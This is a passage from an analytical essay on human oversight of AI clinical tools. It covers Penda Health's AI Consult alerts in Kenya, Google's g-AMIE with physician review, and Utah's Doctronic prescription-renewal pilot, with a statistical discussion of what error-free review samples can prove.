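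Freitas and Gharib had a way to measure missed attacks, which the university study lacked. They took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts about one phase of the attack, and checked whether the agent could recover that activity from the raw records. With GPT-5.4, the agent recovered 66% of the hidden activity, and 97% of what it reported was correct. The test covered only ten incidents, and the experts who judged the results worked for the company that sells the product. But the researchers knew what they had removed, so they could count what the agent failed to find. A security centre could do something similar by placing tickets with known answers in its analysts' queue and counting how many attacks the analyst and the agent miss together.

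## Kenyan clinics: alerts that clinicians may overrule

Clinics can learn more about their missed cases than a security centre can, because researchers can phone patients two weeks later to ask how they are. In 2025 researchers phoned more than 9,000 patients of Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own authority, often with no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool inside the electronic patient record that comments on the officers' notes.

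AI Consult reverses the roles at the university security centre, where an agent investigated and an analyst reviewed its draft. At Penda, the officer examines the patient and chooses a treatment, the software reviews her decisions, and she decides whether to act on the review.

### From a button to a traffic light

The first version of the tool gave advice only when officers asked for it. They clicked a button, chose one of several preset requests, such as a summary or a management plan, and received comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) followed its use over 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Officers used the tool in 4% of visits at the start and 47% by the end.

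*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and which runs automatically. Whenever the officer finishes a key part of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medication) and moves on, the software sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing. She may then keep her plan unchanged. If she changes it, the software runs the check again.

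Penda first considered waiting to run the check until the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. But by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient, and found it awkward to take them back. The colour thresholds also took several attempts. Early versions showed red so often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed that rule, but missing vital signs still triggered red.

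AI Consult makes recommendations at several points in a visit, but it has almost no freedom to plan. The record software determines when the model runs, and the model can't search or call tools, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an agent gathers the evidence. But it shows how experts using a deployed system exercise their right to refuse its advice, because every recommendation goes to a trained person with full authority to ignore it. The officer collected the facts herself, so she is also better placed to judge the advice than an analyst reading an agent's file.

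### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. In the study, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, but their counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

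After a first month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool and 35% without it, while about 49% had a treatment error with the tool and 57% without it. The treatment figures may be so high partly because the grade also covered patient education and follow-up instructions.

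The graders often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians graded the same visits, their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians graded notes, which the tool is designed to criticise. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who asked about allergies with and without the tool, but wrote the answer down only when AI Consult prompted her, would appear to have improved. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. They acknowledge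 that the difference may have arisen because clinicians had been writing for a language model.

The effect on patients was less clear. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

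OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physician graders and employed seven of the 18 authors. The tool also ran on an OpenAI model. The study was therefore not independent, although random assignment and blinded graders limit how much OpenAI's interests could have affected the result.

### How coaching changed the response to red alerts

During the rollout, Penda also ran the checks silently for clinicians without the tool, so it could see which alerts they would have received. This let it compare the two groups on a measure it called "left in red", the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red.

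At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them mostly sound, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians their own rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

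Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which a category's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no comparable fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which is plausible, though clinicians may have partly learned how to write notes that avoid red alerts.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for the improvement, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda had also repaired the tool between them. In the first weeks, the tool had responded slowly and had not always shown red alerts, so clinicians sometimes appeared to ignore advice they had never seen.

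The ranking also has a drawback, because a clinician who knows that her employer counts her unresolved red alerts has a reason to give way to them that has nothing to do with the patient. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions is meant to guard against such pressures. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left almost no visit in red, but a red alert didn't always mean a mistake. Among visits in either group that ended with a red alert on treatment, the physicians found no treatment error in about a third. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing an injection even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

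### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

Four days after the rollout study ended, a separate trial began in all 16 clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Some of the investigators worked for Penda, but the health organisation PATH sponsored the trial.

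The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

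The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. Both can be correct, because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups drew their patients from a different mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more of those patients will have more failures even if the tool makes no difference.

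An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

In each clinic the tool reduces failures by a quarter, yet the group with the tool has more failures overall because more of its patients attended the first clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis allowed each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, which largely removes the problem. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is not firm, because its direction depends on the adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the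 tool. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. Earlier use of AI Consult may also have made the difference between the groups smaller. Roughly half of Penda's clinicians had just used it for 11 weeks, and some of them were presumably in the group without it and still had whatever they had learned.

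The panel again rated notes higher when officers had the tool. Across 2,000 visits, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its claim of better decisions on these ratings. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the higher-rated notes may contain the model's own words. A recorded treatment plan also does not prove that the patient received the treatment.

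The trial offers some reassurance about harm, within limits. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. A simulation after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 outputs that had produced red alerts in the trial. For each one, they judged the advice, how far the officer had followed it, and whether that decision was clinically justified.

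| Panel's judgement | Number of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice safe and appropriate, definitely or mostly | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's decision justified | 284 |
| Officer's decision not justified | 716 |

Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. Officers therefore ignored good advice less than 72% of the time. Partial adherence is probably the main explanation. For example, an officer might drop an antibiotic as an alert recommended but skip the malaria test it also recommended.

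The figures still point to substantial under-reliance. At most 82 alerts gave advice that was neutral or worse, but officers did not fully follow 805 alerts. In at least 723 cases, then, they left out some or all of a recommendation that the panel considered at least mostly safe and appropriate. This is the strongest evidence so far that experts in real work leave good machine advice unused.

How much was lost depends on whether the panel was right. Its six physicians and the model worked only from records, while the officer had the patient in front of her. She might know that the patient had refused the test, could not pay for it, or had already had one elsewhere. If she didn't write this down, the panel would judge her decision a mistake and the model would flag it as one. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be if the panel had examined the patients.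 The low agreement among graders in the earlier study is another reason not to treat any panel's view as the truth.

Some officers may also have received the advice too late. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. These officers could still acknowledge the alert, but acting on it was close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

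Most of the unjustified decisions did not lead to a bad result that the trial could detect. In the earlier study, more than a third of visits began with a red alert in some category, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many common illnesses get better even with imperfect treatment. But a 14-day follow-up would miss slower harms, such as those from untreated high blood pressure or unneeded antibiotics.

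### Officers also followed harmful advice

Officers sometimes relied on the tool too much as well as too little. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked the tool's first version for its most detailed advice. The advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of these visits. The reviewers found a safety concern in the officer's original notes in 547 visits, and the advice led the officer to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them (22%). They also judged 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful, and officers included at least part of 67 of these (58%) in their final notes.

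The comparison suggests that officers were more than twice as likely to accept bad advice as good advice, and the review presents it that way. A less alarming explanation for some of the gap may be that officers tended to stick with their first plan. When the researchers re-examined the responses rated as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already entered. An officer who changes nothing after such a response is counted as having adopted harmful advice, while one who changes nothing after a helpful correction is counted as having ignored good advice.

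Automation bias also occurred. In one published case, an officer prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic on the tool's advice. Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and safety incident reports for the 115 responses and found no patient who had been harmed, though such records can miss unreported harm.

False reassurance may be the greater danger in a tool that comments on decisions people have already made. In Korom and colleagues' study, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the last check on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are therefore a useful guide to the risk of error, but an officer who takes green to mean that her treatment is correct will often be mistaken. The security analysts faced a similar risk with the agent's "benign" drafts, none of which they overturned.

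### Why clinicians passed the tool by

To study the first version, Obong'o and colleagues interviewed and observed 42 staff, mostly clinical officers, in eight clinics. Officers typically decided early in a visit whether the case was familiar, and if it was, they often didn't consult the tool. Several used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, or occasionally to confirm a decision they had already made.

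They also complained that the advice sometimes included medicines not available in Kenya or tests that clinics of this kind rarely do, and that it could differ from the Kenyan protocol, for example on fluids for dehydration. Four participants described mistakes about drugs, such as treating a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. The network was also unreliable, so an answer could arrive late or not at all. Such problems can lead people to disregard good advice along with the bad, and the safety review mentions this loss of confidence as a likely reason officers left so much useful advice unused.

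Dislike of the tool does not seem to have been the cause. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of those. People can evidently approve of advice and still not act on it, so approval ratings are a poor measure of whether a tool changes what they do.

Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians' overconfidence will undermine a tool that waits for a request, because clinicians won't ask for help they don't think they need. The second version removed the need to ask. But the study did not test whether the officers' confidence was misplaced. Skipping the tool for an ordinary cold may be a sensible use of time, for the same reason that analysts skipped a three-minute check of a claim that was probably true. Overconfidence is harmful in cases that look ordinary but aren't, and researchers are unlikely to find those cases by interviewing the clinicians who misjudged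 them.

### Whether the freedom to ignore advice is control or a lost benefit

On one reading, control worked as it should in the trial. The officers examined the patients, were responsible for the decisions, and used the useful advice and ignored the rest. The tool had only what they had typed, and its errors often concerned things that a Kenyan clinician would know. If Penda had forced officers to obey every red alert in the panel's sample, they would have carried out 42 recommendations that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. Physicians in experiments also accept wrong advice from language models when it is persuasive, so a habit of following red alerts would carry its own risk.

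On the other reading, patients lost some of the benefit because officers were free to overrule the tool. In the review of the first version, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan in 362 visits, a quarter of the total, although the tool had given helpful guidance. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Nairobi officer Njeri said that without the tool she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect. During the 2025 rollout, however, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not always appear in those early weeks. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool, and the silent check had produced red alerts for that visit too.

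The rollout gives some reason to prefer the second reading, at least for the early weeks. The left-in-red rate fell by roughly half after Penda repaired the tool and coached its staff, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed the same. If the early refusals had mostly been firm clinical disagreements, a few weeks of coaching should not have changed so many of them. Some officers may have been deferring to the ranking, but physicians' grades for treatment improved over the same period, and pressure alone is unlikely to explain that.

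The evidence doesn't show whether officers considered the alerts they still left unheeded or dismissed them to save time. An officer who reads a red alert and rejects it because the patient has already had the test is using the authority to overrule it, while one who closes the pop-up to get to the next patient is not. The record shows the same colour in both cases. Penda could learn more by asking for a brief explanation whenever an officer leaves a dangerous finding, such as low oxygen, unresolved. It would have to limit this to a small number of alerts, because its clinicians already complain of alert fatigue and people soon start to fill compulsory text boxes with stock replies such as "noted".

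Inattention does relatively little harm in this design. If an officer ignores AI Consult, the patient receives the same care as without it. But when an agent proposes the treatment and a physician has to approve it, a physician who clicks without reading lets the agent's plan reach the patient unchecked. Penda's results therefore can't show how safe an inattentive expert would be in that role, even one who clicked just as quickly.

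## Physician sign-off: a simulated clinic and prescription renewals in Utah

Under physician sign-off, a physician must approve the agent's proposal before anything reaches the patient. An organisation can require approval in every case, or only until the agent has built up a good record. Google tested the first arrangement in a simulated clinic in 2025. Utah has agreed to the second for prescription renewals, in a pilot with real patients, but physicians there were still approving every renewal in October 2026.

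### How g-AMIE prepares a case

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a "guardrailed" version, g-AMIE, which can interview patients but not give them individual medical advice. They define such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a drug, test or referral, tailored to the patient. A physician reviews the case later, when she has time. Live supervision is more demanding. At the telehealth company Alan, for example, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

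g-AMIE consists of three agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases.

1. It asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's medical background. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned, and decides whether to keep asking or move on.
2. It drafts a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and asks questions that would help to distinguish between them. It revises the list at each turn until its confidence is high or it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
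3. It summarises the conversation, invites corrections and questions, and tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, making at most three attempts per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may supply one. People also find individual advice hard to identify. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement on which ones contained it was 80%.

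The third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four sections: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician can measure (objective), the diagnosis (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The agent writes the sections in that order so that it bases the diagnosis on facts it has already recorded. It then drafts a message to the patient.

The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message before she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The transcript lets her quickly check whether the patient mentioned a symptom that appears in the note, but she has to notice for herself any question that g-AMIE failed to ask.

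### Sixty simulated consultations

Patient actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a physician's supervision. The 20 primary care physicians had a median of 4.5 years' experience. All the clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice and produce the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Independent physicians graded the drafts and the reviewed versions.

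| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as graded by a language model | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

These figures do not show that g-AMIE is better than a physician in an ordinary consultation. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the set-up probably underestimates clinicians' capabilities. Physicians usually talk to patients, form a diagnosis as they go and explain it. In the study, they had to type, keep their conclusions to themselves and follow a procedure they had not been specifically trained in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also funded the study. The results are more informative about what a reviewing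 physician adds, because the reviewers handled all three kinds of draft in the same way.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. The saving could be smaller in a real clinic, because a spoken visit might take less time than a typed consultation. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. In interviews, reviewers said reading and editing the notes took considerable effort.

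### What the physicians' edits changed

Across all three groups, the reviewers judged that 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit, most often in the plan. But the independent graders found that edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

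This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers have less to correct in better drafts and are more likely to make them worse. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20, so chance is a possible but not especially good explanation. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may also have contributed, since a draft that gets an unusually high grade will tend to get a lower one the second time.

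Some of the edits that lowered the grades may have been reasonable. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by cutting its justification of the diagnosis, which could have made the diagnosis look less well supported. They also corrected factual errors, and the grades may not fully reflect those corrections. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, and that the transcript made this easier. Edits also tended to improve the follow-up arrangements, but they made the choice of tests worse.

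The graders considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43% they thought she should have edited the message differently, and in the remaining 7% they thought she had too little information to decide. The interface may have been part of the problem, because reviewers complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient or escalate the case. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, it limited their causal power. Letting the reviewer send the patient a single question would be an obvious improvement, since a physician who needs one more fact should not have to choose between sending the message without it and arranging another consultation.

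The study therefore gives little reason to think that sign-off reliably improves an agent's diagnoses. Sign-off might still prevent a rare, dangerous mistake, but 60 cases are too few to test that.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic, a New York company, offers an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the Doctronic pilot as the first in the country in which an AI system takes part in decisions about prescription renewals with a state's approval.

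The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Although the title says "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

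The agreement's list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, cholesterol drugs, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. It also includes the diabetes drug metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, although the state describes the list as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Physicians normally check kidney function in patients taking metformin and thyroid function in patients taking levothyroxine.

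A renewal takes four steps.

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software queries Surescripts, a network with records of patients' prescriptions, for a more recent version of the prescription.
3. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health.
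4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, and either proposes a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

A case always goes to a physician if there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, conflicting information, or possible complications from the drug, or if the case is complex or outside the guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. A program can detect a changed dose by comparing two records, but the agreement doesn't define how complex a case must be before a physician sees it. Much of the escalation therefore depends on how the software assesses a case.

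### Review that ends after a quota

The agreement reduces the physician's role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, gives the first quota as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The list has nine classes, so the reported quota would require about 2,250 reviews before physicians stepped back.

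The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, so reaching the quota is not supposed to be enough. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The state can stop the pilot at any time, but physicians and patients cannot tell in advance what result would count as failure.

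The move to phase 2 is the larger change for the physician, because she still reviews every case but does so after the renewal has been issued. If she finds a mistake on Friday in a renewal from Monday, she can call the patient, who may already have taken the drug for several days. In this phase, the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a bad renewal before the patient receives the drug. Doctronic has to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI system.

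### Who is liable for a harmful renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and injured patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. The company must also cover claims against the state offices involved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

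Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary is cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients.

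Under the agreement, the state's licensing division also will not discipline a prescriber for relying on the software if her only role is to be the named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient. This seems fair to a physician who never saw the case, but a physician's name on a renewal therefore doesn't show that a physician considered it. The named prescriber need not understand the system or accept responsibility for its behaviour, so someone at Doctronic would have to do both to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

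### Objections from physicians and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that a patient might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

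Officials refused the next day. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had vetted it before launch and a physician was approving every renewal. They also suggested that the board had bypassed the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a meeting. According to State of Utah minutes, the board later ratified the letter unanimously in a meeting.

The reply is convincing for phase 1 but less convincing for the later phases, when most patients would receive renewals that no physician had approved in advance. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example of what might go wrong: a patient who comes for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and somebody has to judge whether the drug caused it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association,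 also warned of serious risks if AI prescribes without physicians' input.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor" and claims it checks more things than physicians usually do, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company's evidence for these claims is thin. In its own study of 500 urgent care cases, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions, and the company's founders co-wrote the study.

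Critics also pointed out that the software does not require a patient's health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that a blood test last month revealed kidney disease. In the May memorandum, officials accepted that a full record would support better decisions, but argued that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than Doctronic has. Clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may in some circumstances give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The officials conceded that the comparison is limited, because changes over time matter most in long-term illness.

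They decided not to require access to the record, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. They recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline for a reason. They also cited an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. This is a good reason to make renewals easier, but faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also stop taking drugs due to cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

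The board's members had more influence on the drug list. After public comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, officials proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and similar drugs. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, they proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

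### Five months of results

About three months into the pilot, Utah updated its page for the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though officials thought harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

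The state later released figures for the first five months, which TechTarget summarises. The software proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed with 91% of those proposals. In the other 9%, she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and the physician considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

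| Software's decision | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Escalate | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The software escalated about three-quarters of the cases that the physician thought needed a closer look, which is useful. The quarter it missed came to 6.5 renewals per 100 requests, and under the rules for phases 2 and 3, these would have gone to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. Most would probably have done no harm, since a physician may want a test result without thinking the drug is dangerous. But the physician questioned one in 11 of the renewals the software proposed, so the review was more than a formality.

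The physicians based their judgement on information the software had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new diagnosis and it was missing from her prescription history, the software and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, also cautions that the figures come from a limited number of cases and from physicians in the programme.

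### What 250 clean cases would prove

Suppose that the results had been better, and physicians had reviewed 250 renewals, one for each patient, without finding a single error. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^250. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. For *n* cases,

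(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 250 cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. Finding no errors in those cases would therefore be good evidence against an error rate of 5%, but it would be compatible with one error in every 100 renewals. That rate may be tolerable if the typical error is a missing laboratory result, but it would be alarming if the typical error put someone in hospital.

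| True rate of serious harm | Chance of seeing none in 250 cases | Chance of seeing none in 1,250 cases | Expected number per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Less than 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, physicians would probably see no such cases in phase 1, and there would be an almost three in ten chance of their seeing none in phases 1 and 2 combined. To lower the upper bound on the rate of serious errors to one in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding one.

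The calculation also holds only if the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes about 3/(*n* × *d*). For a physician who catches half of the errors, the bound is 2.4%. If a physician approved everything without reading it, the record would show no errors however many the software made. The bound also excludes errors that no reviewer could detect from the software's file, such as those caused by an undisclosed diagnosis.

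With a single quota for the whole list, the state learns even less about individual drugs. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and all ten renewals were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) The reported version of the rule, with 250 reviews in every class, would have given the state much better information about each class.

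The software may also change after the count. Doctronic's proposal, part of the agreement, provides for regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety settings but includes no rule for restarting the review after an update. Mello warns more generally that vendors may change a tool substantially after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. The monthly samples in phase 3 would help detect a new fault that affects many patients. If the fault were rare, the samples would include only 5 to 10% of the harmful renewals, and only after the pharmacy had received them, so the state would have to rely mainly on reports from patients, pharmacists and hospitals.

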